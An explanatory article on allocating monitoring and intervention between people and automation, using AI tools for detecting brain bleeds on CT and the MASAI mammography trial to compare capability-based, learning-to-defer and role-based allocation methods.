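# Allocating monitoring and intervention between people and automation by the requirements of the human role

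## What function allocation decides

Function allocation is the design decision about which functions of a system people perform, which machines perform and which the two perform together. Designers of cockpits, power-plant control rooms and factory lines have made this decision for decades, and every organisation that uses an AI system makes it too, often without calling it function allocation. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, designers first identify the functions that a system needs in order to reach its goals, and then assign them. A function is a piece of work described without naming who or what does it. For example, "find the scans that show bleeding" is a function, and giving that work to a radiologist is an allocation. When the work goes to a machine, the result is automation, which *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design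 standard, defines as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person formerly carried out.

Function allocation need not be all or nothing, or permanent. Inagaki distinguishes sharing, where a person and a computer work on one function at the same time, as in power steering, from trading, where they take turns. Airline pilots trade control of the aircraft's course and height with automation. They usually handle both at take-off, often hand both over in cruise, and may take one back for the landing. An allocation therefore has to specify who does the work and when.

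With AI systems, much of the difficulty is allocating the work of the people who oversee them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that regulators and companies often propose human oversight as a safeguard but typically don't specify what it should involve. Their framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, supplies the definitions and the running example below.

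### The task and the oversight of the task

A hospital takes CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images) of patients with head injuries or suspected strokes. An AI tool highlights suspect regions in each scan and estimates the probability of bleeding inside the skull. Radiologists read the scans with this output available and write the reports that surgeons and stroke teams act on. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's accuracy over time.

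Gaube and colleagues divide this arrangement into two layers. The task layer contains the work of detecting bleeding and providing a diagnosis, together with the tool, the radiologists and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains the work of reducing the risks that arise in the task layer, such as missed bleeds and needless treatment. The layers separate roles, and one person can hold a role in each. A radiologist does both task work and oversight when they read a scan, see that the tool has marked a harmless calcium deposit as blood, override the tool and report the error.

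Oversight also happens on different timescales. The radiologist corrects a single output before it harms a patient. Senior radiologists and safety staff look at weekly or monthly patterns across many patients and can restrict or suspend the tool. Compliance officers and regulators check its use against the law and its approved purpose.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial tools with radiologists at 67 Moscow medical organisations on 3,409 scans, 1,101 of which showed a bleed. The tools on their own missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, which leaves a good deal for people to oversee. The radiologists, who could consult the tools' results but did not have to, missed 12 bleeds and raised 4 false alarms. The tools had caught all 12 of the bleeds the radiologists missed, so in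 each case a correct warning was available and the radiologist's report was still wrong. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because the experts who set the reference answers could see both the radiologists' conclusions and the tools' results.

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. A ward doctor who happens to spot a wrong report is not an overseer, because oversight must be deliberate and nobody gave her that job or trained her for it. The definition allows technology to support oversight, so designers may automate parts of it. It also measures the effectiveness of any form of oversight by how much it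 reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so appointing an overseer does not by itself make oversight effective.

Monitoring means continually comparing a system's behaviour and outputs with a standard, such as a performance threshold, a legal rule or a professional norm. Intervention is the action taken when monitoring reveals a risk. It ranges from correcting one output to halting a process, escalating a decision, or retraining and redesigning the system. Gaube and colleagues add that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is necessary and have enough control to carry it out.

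### Why "the human monitors" is not one function

Assigning "monitoring" to a radiologist gives her several functions, which differ in what they demand of her and in how well a machine could do them. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. They divide monitoring into having the relevant information, detecting a cue in it and interpreting the cue correctly. Inagaki, drawing on research into how experts make decisions, separates working out what is going on from choosing what to do about it. Combining these distinctions and adding the repair work that follows an intervention gives six functions.

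| Function | Radiologist, for one scan | Senior radiologist and safety officer, across scans |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Opens the images, the tool's output, earlier scans and the clinical notes | Collect alert rates, overrides and incident reports |
| Noticing | Sees an abnormality where the tool marked nothing | See that false alarms have risen |
| Diagnosing | Judges that a bright spot is blood and not calcium | Work out whether a software update or a new scanner is the cause |
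| Deciding | Chooses to override the tool | Choose to limit the tool to certain patients |
| Acting | Changes the report and alerts the neurosurgeons | Suspend the tool and inform the vendor |
| Recovering | Traces a wrong report that has already gone out and corrects the care that followed | Arrange a second reading of scans from the faulty period and settle when the tool may return |

A machine can take over one of these functions without changing who performs the others. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates part of the noticing. Five separately trained models read the same scan as the hospital's commercial tool, and the system counts how many agree with the tool. Low agreement signals the radiologist to set aside the tool's answer and read the scan as usual.

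The commercial tool was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. In 454 of those cases, at least one of the five models disagreed with it. In the other 138, all five agreed with its wrong answer, mostly because the bleed was extremely faint or something else in the image closely resembled blood. Those 138 are just under 5% of all scans, which Fang and colleagues call a small percentage, but they are nearly a quarter of the tool's errors, and that proportion matters more to an overseer. The models also split on 848 scans that the tool had read correctly, so a split vote is only grounds for a closer look, and the radiologist still has to diagnose, decide and act. On the 138 scans with a unanimous wrong answer, she also has to notice the error herself, because the system gives no warning.

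### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a standard vocabulary for describing how much of a job a machine has taken over. The model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing an action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Most of the six functions above fit easily into these stages, with noticing and much of diagnosing falling under analysis. Recovering has no stage of its own because it involves going through all four again.

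For the degree of automation, the usual yardstick is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank originated in 1978. In the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces, the levels run as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
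6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, and then carries the action out.
7. It carries the action out and then necessarily informs the person.
8. It informs the person afterwards only on request.
9. It informs the person afterwards only if its own rules call for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight, because at level 6 the automation no longer needs a person to act first and goes ahead unless someone stops it. An absent or distracted overseer therefore lets an error through, where at level 5 they would have caused a delay.

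The head-scan tool can be set at very different points on this scale. The US FDA's *Product Classification* already has a category for a low setting, "triage and notification" software, which identifies or prioritises urgent scans for review and reports nothing else from its analysis.

Under this classification by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the software gathers and analyses the images automatically but gives the radiologist no proposed diagnosis beyond the flag. The tool is therefore at or near level 1 for the wording of the report. For the order in which radiologists read the scans, it is at level 4 if it proposes an order and at level 7 if it rearranges the list and shows that it has done so.

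For a high setting, suppose the hospital lets the same tool issue the report whenever it finds no bleeding, unless a radiologist objects within ten minutes. Deciding and acting are now both at level 6, although the image analysis has not changed. In the Moscow figures, the tools missed 45 bleeds. Those scans would wait in the ordinary queue for a radiologist under the low setting, whereas under the high setting each would get a report of "no bleeding" unless a radiologist caught the error in time.

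The attraction of the high setting is speed. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a study of 375 emergency patients, the tool took 11.9 minutes on average and the radiologists took 70.9. However, Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite reading times of roughly 8 to 14 minutes for such a head scan, so most of the radiologists' 70.9 minutes was probably waiting. If so, software that only reorders the queue could remove much of the delay for the patients it flags, while radiologists would still write every report.

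Even a modest setting changes the radiologist's work. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". One study in the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that the median reading took 1 minute 14 seconds longer when the tool raised a false alarm, and 1 minute 5 seconds longer when it missed a bleed.

### Two starting points

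Stages and levels describe an allocation, but a designer still needs a way to choose one. One way is capability-based allocation, which assigns each function to whichever performs it better, a person or a machine. Inagaki calls this comparison allocation, and its best-known tool is the Fitts list of 1951. The result depends on how the designer measures performance. In the studies above, radiologists are more accurate and the tools are faster.

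In role-based allocation, the designer first states what the person is in the system to do, then works out what that role requires (information, time, skill, authority), and automates only tasks that support the role or can be fully separated from it. If a radiologist is there to keep an automated tool's errors from reaching patients, she plausibly needs to form her own view of a scan before she sees the tool's answer. She also needs regular practice reading scans and the authority to overrule the tool.

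These questions can produce opposite answers for the same function. Suppose a later version of the tool matches the radiologists' accuracy and keeps its speed. Comparing their performance would assign the first reading of each scan to the tool, and the radiologist would see only what it flags. If the allocation starts from her role instead, she does the first reading and the tool reads second, perhaps with a hold on the report when the two disagree. Khoruzhaya and colleagues also favour using AI as a second reader, but because the AI and the radiologists missed different bleeds.

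Role-based allocation can also give a machine work that a person would do better, so it is not a general preference for keeping work with people. Consider picking out doubtful reports for audit. A senior radiologist who compared each report with its scan might well do this better than a vote among five models, in which case allocating by comparative performance gives her the job. But if her role is to find patterns of error across thousands of scans, she lacks the time to check each report, and allocating by role gives the first sift to the models.

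A defender of comparison could reasonably reply that the designer should compare whole arrangements of people and machines rather than individual readers. But the designer already needs some account of what the person contributes to each arrangement to draw up the ones worth comparing.

Leftover allocation skips both questions. It automates every function that technology can automate and gives people whatever remains. In the hospital, the tool would read the scans, order the queue and draft the reports. The radiologist would read the scans that the tool handles badly, such as those blurred by movement or taken after surgery, answer the telephone and sign the reports. Inagaki objects that this strategy ignores human characteristics and may leave operators unable to tell whether they or the automation are responsible for a function. Monitoring easily becomes a leftover too. Someone has to watch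 the tool, and that work falls to the radiologist whether or not she has time to look at what she signs. Gaube and colleagues warn of this outcome, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

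## Allocation by comparing capabilities

The Fitts list, the main tool of capability-based allocation, comes from research on air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) set out the views of ten psychologists, including Fitts, who were planning research for a US board that developed air-navigation equipment. Nobody yet knew whether future controllers would direct aircraft themselves, monitor automatic equipment or have no role in the system. The group therefore asked what people and machines each do better.

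### The Fitts list

Their answer has eleven statements, six in favour of people and five in favour of machines.

| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Doing the same routine task over and over |
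| Improvising and adapting their procedures | Holding information briefly and then clearing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part when they need it | Reasoning deductively from given rules, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively, from particular observations to a general principle | Carrying out many different operations at once |
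| Exercising judgement | |

The psychologists could cite measurements for some of these statements. For example, pilots who suddenly had to level an aircraft by its instruments took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, and an automatic pilot would respond much faster. The psychologists admitted that other statements were little better than informed opinion.

Designers later turned the list into a procedure, often called MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer breaks the system's work into functions and describes each in terms that apply to both people and machines, such as speed, sensitivity or memory. The designer then assigns each function to whichever they judge to be better at it. Fitts and his co-authors, however, called their comparisons a starting point and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build. They also wrote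 that cost, training and the need to maintain rarely used skills affect the decision.

In the running example's hospital, the radiologist would search for faint bleeding under the 1951 list, because the list includes detecting weak signals and recognising patterns among people's strengths. The machine would run the same check on every scan that arrives overnight. But a general list cannot settle whether this tool reads scans better than these radiologists, so the designer needs error counts for both, like those from Moscow. Machine-learning researchers have built a method that uses such counts to compare the two separately for each case.

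### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a machine-learning system answers some cases itself and passes the rest to an expert, usually a person. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced the problem in 2018. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a system with two parts: a classifier that predicts answers, and a "rejector" that first assigns each case to the classifier or the expert. A wrong answer from either one incurs a loss, and the goal is to minimize the expected loss over all cases.

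The expert's time costs something too. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a version of the deferral cost with two parts: a weight α that applies when the expert is wrong, and a fixed charge β for consulting the expert at all. If the person errs on a given kind of case with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and an error costs the same whoever makes it, the case should go to the person when

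α × *h* + β < α × *m*

or, equivalently, when the person's advantage in accuracy, *m* − *h*, is larger than β/α.

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 1 and the radiologist errs in 3% of cases. Her expected cost is 100 × 0.03 + 1 = 4. If the machine errs in 5% of cases, its expected cost is 5 and the case goes to her. If the machine errs in 3.5%, its expected cost is 3.5 and the case stays with the machine, even though it is wrong more often than she is. The break-even point is a machine error rate of 4%, because her error rate must be one percentage point lower than the machine's to offset the cost of her review.

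The result depends on the cost assigned to an error as well as on accuracy. If a missed bleed costs 1,000 instead of 100, her expected cost is 31 and the machine's at 3.5% is 35, so the same case goes back to her. Data on error rates can't determine the cost of a missed bleed. Someone in the hospital has to decide how bad it is compared with a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

Comparing capabilities case by case can produce better results than giving the whole job to either the person or the machine. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 900 are straightforward and 100 are difficult. The machine misreads 1% of the straightforward scans and 12% of the difficult ones, while the radiologist misreads 3% of both. On average, the machine alone would make 21 errors and the radiologist alone would make 30. If she reads only the difficult scans and the machine reads the rest, they would average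 12 errors in total, and she would read 100 scans instead of 1,000.

To learn such a rule, the system needs past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The true loss is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever a case moves between the system and the expert, so researchers train the system on an easier substitute called a surrogate loss. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that work on these methods generally assumes this data is available, although collecting it costs money. In the hospital, radiologists would have to read many scans just so the system could learn which ones it didn't need to send them.

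### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

Some of the strongest evidence for dividing work by relative performance comes from breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or roughly one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. This low yield makes the second reading an obvious candidate for reallocation.

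Lång and colleagues ran the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) at four screening sites. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, an AI tool first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In earlier studies of the same tool, examinations scored 10 contained 87–90% of the cancers that screening found.

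The radiologists in the AI group could see the risk score. For scores of 8 and above, the tool also marked suspicious areas, which they viewed after first looking at the unmarked images. They had instructions to call back every woman in the highest-scoring 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

The trial's reasoning was similar to that of learning to defer. A second reading takes about as much time for one woman as for another, so the trial used that time where it was most likely to find a cancer. This was not learning to defer in the strict sense, because nobody calculated for each woman whether the tool or a radiologist was more likely to be wrong.

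The trial randomised 105,934 women, and the researchers excluded 19 of them from the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with the full trial's detection rates, as given in *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), and with Lång and colleagues' reading counts for the first 80,020 women analysed.

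| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings (first 80,020 women) | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Over the whole trial, radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found about 29% more cancers. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just below that limit. AI-supported reading was therefore non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

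Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have harmed the woman. Among the first 80,020 women, the AI group had 41 more detected cancers than the control group, and 22 of these were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Sánchez notes that the trial did not have breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint, so its effect on both is unknown. The trial also tested the risk scores, the marks and the call-back instruction as a package, so the contribution of each is unknown. All the readings took place at one mammography unit, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

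A radiologist still read every examination in MASAI, so the trial supports giving the tool control over only the second reading. AJMC (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which compared several arrangements on the same women. When AI replaced one of the two radiologists, it and the remaining radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI with no radiologist found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04), which also counted as non-inferior. The trial compared whole arrangements instead of individual readers, as a careful defender of comparison would want.

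### When the combination beats the better of the two

MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI support. A stricter test is whether a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, applied this test to 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

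According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), combining people with AI usually outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them also tended to reduce performance in decision tasks and improve it in tasks where people create something, such as writing. The overall shortfall disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which at the time might have been a sign that newer systems were reducing it.

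A later update gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the first review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer comparisons. The results also varied widely between experiments. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the update, and the human authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

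Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Doctors who had the model scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Doctors with the model probably scored lower than the model alone because a person can improve on a better machine only by overruling it when it is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. Someone who is less accurate than the machine will often do the opposite.

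In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different subtasks, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that experiments may underrate combinations if they don't give people feedback that helps them learn when the AI is wrong. It also cites good evidence that combinations outperform both people alone and AI alone when the two judge independently and a formula merges their answers.

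These findings support comparing the capabilities of people and machines rather than adding a person to every automated decision. If the machine is clearly better at a decision, adding a person will on average make the results worse. This inference is less secure when the person is an overseer, because most of these experiments score average performance on a task, whereas an overseer's purpose is to reduce harm. Stopping one disastrous error may be worth a slightly lower average. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that their estimates do not cover longer-term effects, such as whether people keep their skills.

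### Objections to allocating by comparison

A comparison is valid only until one side changes. In the worked example, the allocation of the case changed when the machine's error rate fell from 5% to 3.5%, and a software update could cause that drop overnight. The left-hand column of the Fitts list has become dated for the same reason. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, observes that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. It suggests that the division into "people are better at" and "machines are better at" may no longer have a role in allocating tasks.

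Learning to defer can accommodate all of this by recalculating its rule whenever new data arrive, but people's jobs adjust more slowly. When a hospital stops giving radiologists a certain kind of scan, they also stop practising on it. If a new scanner later pushes the tool's error rate back above 4%, the rule will return those scans to the radiologist based on her earlier 3% error rate, which may no longer be accurate. Sánchez reports a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Because this is a single before-and-after study, something else may have caused the fall, but it illustrates how the human performance used in the comparison can change.

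Dekker and Woods made a general form of this objection in 2002. They rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a designer can match to functions one by one. Automating a function changes the work around it and gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often in ways the designer did not expect. Dekker and Woods therefore advised developers to ask how automated systems can become effective "team players" that coordinate with people, instead of asking who does what.

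Learning to defer makes the disputed assumption explicit. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* models the expert as a fixed predictor. A well-trained deferral rule can account for sending the radiologist harder scans, because it can estimate her error rate separately for each kind of case. But it cannot represent a change in the radiologist herself. If losing the easy scans raises her error rate on the difficult ones from 3% to 6%, her expected cost rises to 7, and the rule still sends her cases that the machine could have handled at a cost of 5.

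MASAI contains a small example of automation changing the work it is added to. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read examinations alone. This rule had little effect in the trial because 15 of the 16 radiologists met it. However, a clinic that kept the rule for years would limit its newest radiologists to the highest-scoring tenth of examinations, and they would need another way to learn what ordinary mammograms look like.

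Assignments that are sensible individually can also add up to more work than a person can do. Suppose the rule sends a radiologist 60 difficult scans during an eight-hour shift. At ten minutes per scan, which is within the range that Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite, she would need ten hours. The rule doesn't account for this, because its charge for a review is 1 whether she is idle or has 40 scans waiting. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds limits on workload. A designer could also raise the charge when the queue is long. Raising it to 3, for example, moves the break-even point from 4% to 6%, so the machine handles more of the scans.

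Both remedies control how much work she gets, but neither ensures that her tasks form a coherent job. She may still spend the day on the scans that the tool handles badly, answer alarms in between, and never follow a patient from the first scan to the last. A separate comparison of capabilities could justify each of those assignments. The designer can see the problem only by looking at the whole job, which the comparisons don't require.

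For human oversight, the most serious objection to allocating functions by comparing capabilities is that it leaves people to monitor the machines. Once a machine has been given a function, someone has to check that it still performs it well enough, and designers tend to give that work to a person because judgement and flexibility are supposed to be human strengths. Yet Fitts and his co-authors themselves called people poor monitors and proposed that machines should monitor people instead. Later research on vigilance has also found that people miss more rare signals the longer they watch.

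Learning to defer spares people this tedious job only because it leaves out monitoring. When the machine keeps a class of cases on which it has a 3.5% error rate, no person sees any of those cases, including the ones it gets wrong. The hospital also stops collecting the radiologist's answers on them, so it gradually loses the data it needs to check whether the original comparison still holds.

The hospital could fix this by sending the radiologist a random sample of the cases that the machine keeps. Under the rule, however, each of those reviews is a small waste, because it carries a loss of 4 instead of the machine's 3.5. The hospital may have excellent reasons to accept the extra 0.5, such as finding out whether the tool has deteriorated. Those reasons concern the radiologist's role, which a comparison of error rates on single cases does not take into account.

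### The defence by de Winter and Dodou

About sixty years after the list appeared, de Winter and Dodou defended it against most of these criticisms. They argue that it is better understood as a scientific theory that explains and predicts which functions designers automate than as a design method, which is how critics have judged it. The theory's central claim is that people automate a function once a machine does it better than they do. De Winter and Dodou find that this fits aviation, robotics and driving, where machines mostly gather data and handle routine control while people diagnose, plan and decide. They concede that machines have overtaken people on some of the list's eleven statements.

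De Winter and Dodou also count the list's simplicity as a scientific merit. Researchers have proposed many models that are more detailed, but these tend to cover narrow situations. One calculates how long a car should delay messages to its driver from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road. The result is precise, but it doesn't help anyone allocate work in a control room, and de Winter and Dodou doubt that the model would be valid outside the laboratory. They accept that thinking about teamwork, as Dekker and Woods recommend, reveals factors that a designer should consider. But they object that this approach gives no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function and makes few predictions that evidence could prove wrong.

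The defence is persuasive about the list as a description, but it is much less help to someone who has to make an allocation, because a theory that correctly predicts what organisations automate would be just as accurate if they regularly automated the wrong things. The list also gives no guidance where people and machines perform about equally well, and the ScreenTrustCAD results suggest that reading mammograms may now be such a case. Fitts wrote in 1962 that his attempt to make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

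The complaint that the list's rivals offer no definite answer is harder to dismiss. A hospital manager deciding whether the tool may issue reports without a radiologist can act on "4 against 3.5", even if she doubts the numbers, and she can say which new measurement would change her mind. She cannot decide this from advice to make the tool a good team player. A method that starts from the human role has to lead her to an equally definite answer.

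## Methods that start from the human role

The advice to settle the human role first comes from the same 1951 report as the list of what people and machines do better. Before comparing the two, Fitts and his co-authors asked what job a person could have in a future air traffic control system. They described four possibilities. Equipment could do everything, with people only building and maintaining it. It could do the work while people watched and took over in an emergency. It could do most of the work and leave certain critical functions to people. Or people could do most of the critical tasks themselves, aided by better displays, computers and communication links.

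### What the 1951 report asked of a human role

The group judged the second possibility, automatic control with a human monitor, by what it would require of the monitor. A controller who takes over in an emergency can decide sensibly only if she understands the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. She therefore has to stay alert and informed through long periods when nothing is wrong. But people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. The group concluded that designers should be very cautious about assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines fail.

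This conclusion rests on a role requirement, which is something a person must have or be able to do for the role to achieve its purpose. A monitor needs a current picture of the traffic, but monitoring makes that picture hard to keep.

Fitts and his co-authors drew two principles for human work from this. It should be active, because activity keeps people alert, up to date and in practice, and it should be interesting in itself. For safety, they wanted machines to monitor people, as they had long done on the railways, where staff kept the trains moving and automatic equipment had the main responsibility for preventing collisions. Equipment in a control centre could similarly prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

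There was little evidence for this in 1951. The group called its view that people are poor monitors a hypothesis and suggested testing it in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. It also acknowledged that people might be more dependable monitors than machines in special cases.

They had firmer evidence that an allocation can unintentionally damage a role. They found wide dissatisfaction with new flight-progress boards in the control centres they studied. Most centres had arranged the boards so that the controller's assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistant therefore could not help with much of the work and learned little about it, and the aviation authority faced the prospect of opening special schools to train controllers. Comparing the speed of the old and new boards would not have revealed these problems.

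### People and machines as complements

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines, because the comparison describes people in the terms engineers use to specify machines. Once a task is described that way, an engineer can usually build a machine to do it, and the person looks like an inferior component. Jordan proposed treating people and machines as complementary, so that a good design uses people's flexibility to make up for the inflexibility of machines, and machines' consistency to make up for the inconsistency of people.

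Dekker and Woods (2002) later rejected such comparisons too. Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, call people and machines complementary components rather than competitors. Designers who adopt this aim still need a procedure for achieving it.

### Separating control from monitoring

In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report on airline cockpits, Wiener and Curry (1980) took a step towards a method that starts from the human role. They first listed the goals of a flight: a very small risk of accidents, a smooth ride, low cost, cooperation with other traffic and a healthy working environment for the crew. These goals are the same however much of the flying is automated. Wiener and Curry also assumed that airliners would carry a crew for the foreseeable future, because the public and politicians would not accept an empty cockpit. They then asked when a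 person should be part of the control loop, and how much including or excluding that person would compromise these goals.

The division of work between pilot and automation varies by task, even within a single flight. An aircraft's fast side-to-side oscillations are usually too quick for a person to damp, so a machine does it. Either the pilot or the autopilot can hold a course. Choosing another airport in bad weather depends on the forecast, the runway, fuel prices, passenger facilities and many other factors. Wiener and Curry expected pilots to keep that decision, partly because of legal liability and social pressure.

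Their main contribution is to treat the automation of control and the automation of monitoring as two independent choices. Warning systems count as automation too, since they do monitoring that a person would otherwise do. The two choices give four basic arrangements:

| | A person monitors | A machine monitors |
|---|---|---|
| **A person controls** | The pilot flies by hand and watches the instruments | The pilot flies by hand and a warning system watches for high ground |
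| **A machine controls** | The autopilot lands the aircraft and the pilots watch it | The autopilot flies and an alarm sounds if the aircraft leaves its assigned height |

A designer who automates control without considering monitoring leaves the pilots watching the autopilot, the job the 1951 group warned about. Wiener and Curry associate heavy automation with boredom, complacency and declining competence, but they also associate manual work with fatigue and high workload, so leaving everything to the pilots is not a safe default either.

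The table also includes an arrangement in which the person stays in control and a machine monitors the person. The ground proximity warning system, which the US Congress made mandatory in 1974, works this way. Wiener and Curry report that accidents in which aircraft flew into terrain fell dramatically after the system was introduced, although pilots often complained about false alarms.

A warning still leaves the response to the person. During an approach in 1978, the warning system sounded three times because the aircraft was descending too fast or had its wing flaps set wrongly. The captain carried on, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end. In the Moscow head scans, too, correct warnings did not always lead to correct responses. When a machine monitors a person, the designer therefore has to decide whether the machine may only warn or may also impose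 an automatic hold, which pauses the action until a person decides what to do.

Machines are not suited to every kind of monitoring. Wiener and Curry considered people clearly better at noticing that a colleague had fallen ill or was behaving strangely.

### A procedure for nuclear control rooms

*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) gives a much fuller procedure, developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Designers must agree on the human role before they allocate anything. Pulliam and colleagues argue that a person and an automatic controller cannot simply exchange places, even if both do a task equally well. People must keep ultimate control of what they build, and they must know what the machine is doing whenever it is in control.

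The operator should set the objectives and be able to start or stop the process and override the automation. The operator should also be told what the automation is doing and what it is meant to achieve. The automation must also receive information about the operator's actions, because a control program that doesn't account for them may work against them.

A small team then takes the functions one at a time through a fixed series of questions. In condensed form, these are:

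1. **Must a machine do it?** The answer is yes if the conditions are dangerous to people, if the task is beyond human ability, or if law or safety policy demands automation.
2. **Must a person do it?** The answer is yes if law or a labour agreement demands it, if people need the function to keep control of basic policy or of starting and stopping the plant, or if automation is not feasible.
3. **Does either have a clear advantage?** If so, the function goes to the better performer.
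4. **Can the team divide the function?** A machine might collect and analyse readings, for example, while a person interprets them and decides.
5. **Would any remaining task support the operator?** The team gives people tasks that keep them informed or make the job more satisfying, if they have time for them.
6. **Does the operator now know enough about the plant?** If not, the team reconsiders what it has given to automation.

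If these questions don't settle how to allocate a function, the designers decide by cost or their own preference. When a function is too broad for a single answer, they break it into smaller ones and start again.

For the third question, the team compares the capabilities of the person and the machine, but only after it has defined the role and made the mandatory allocations. The team rates each separately instead of asking only which is better. If both would do the task badly, the designers should change the task. If both would do it well, the designers can decide on other grounds, such as what the operator needs.

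The last two questions concern what Pulliam and colleagues call cognitive support. An operator relies on a mental model, a working picture of how the plant behaves and what state it is in. Operators who make control decisions update this picture as they go, whereas those who only watch learn more slowly and may lose track. Cognitive support therefore includes both displays that provide information and activities that make the operator use it.

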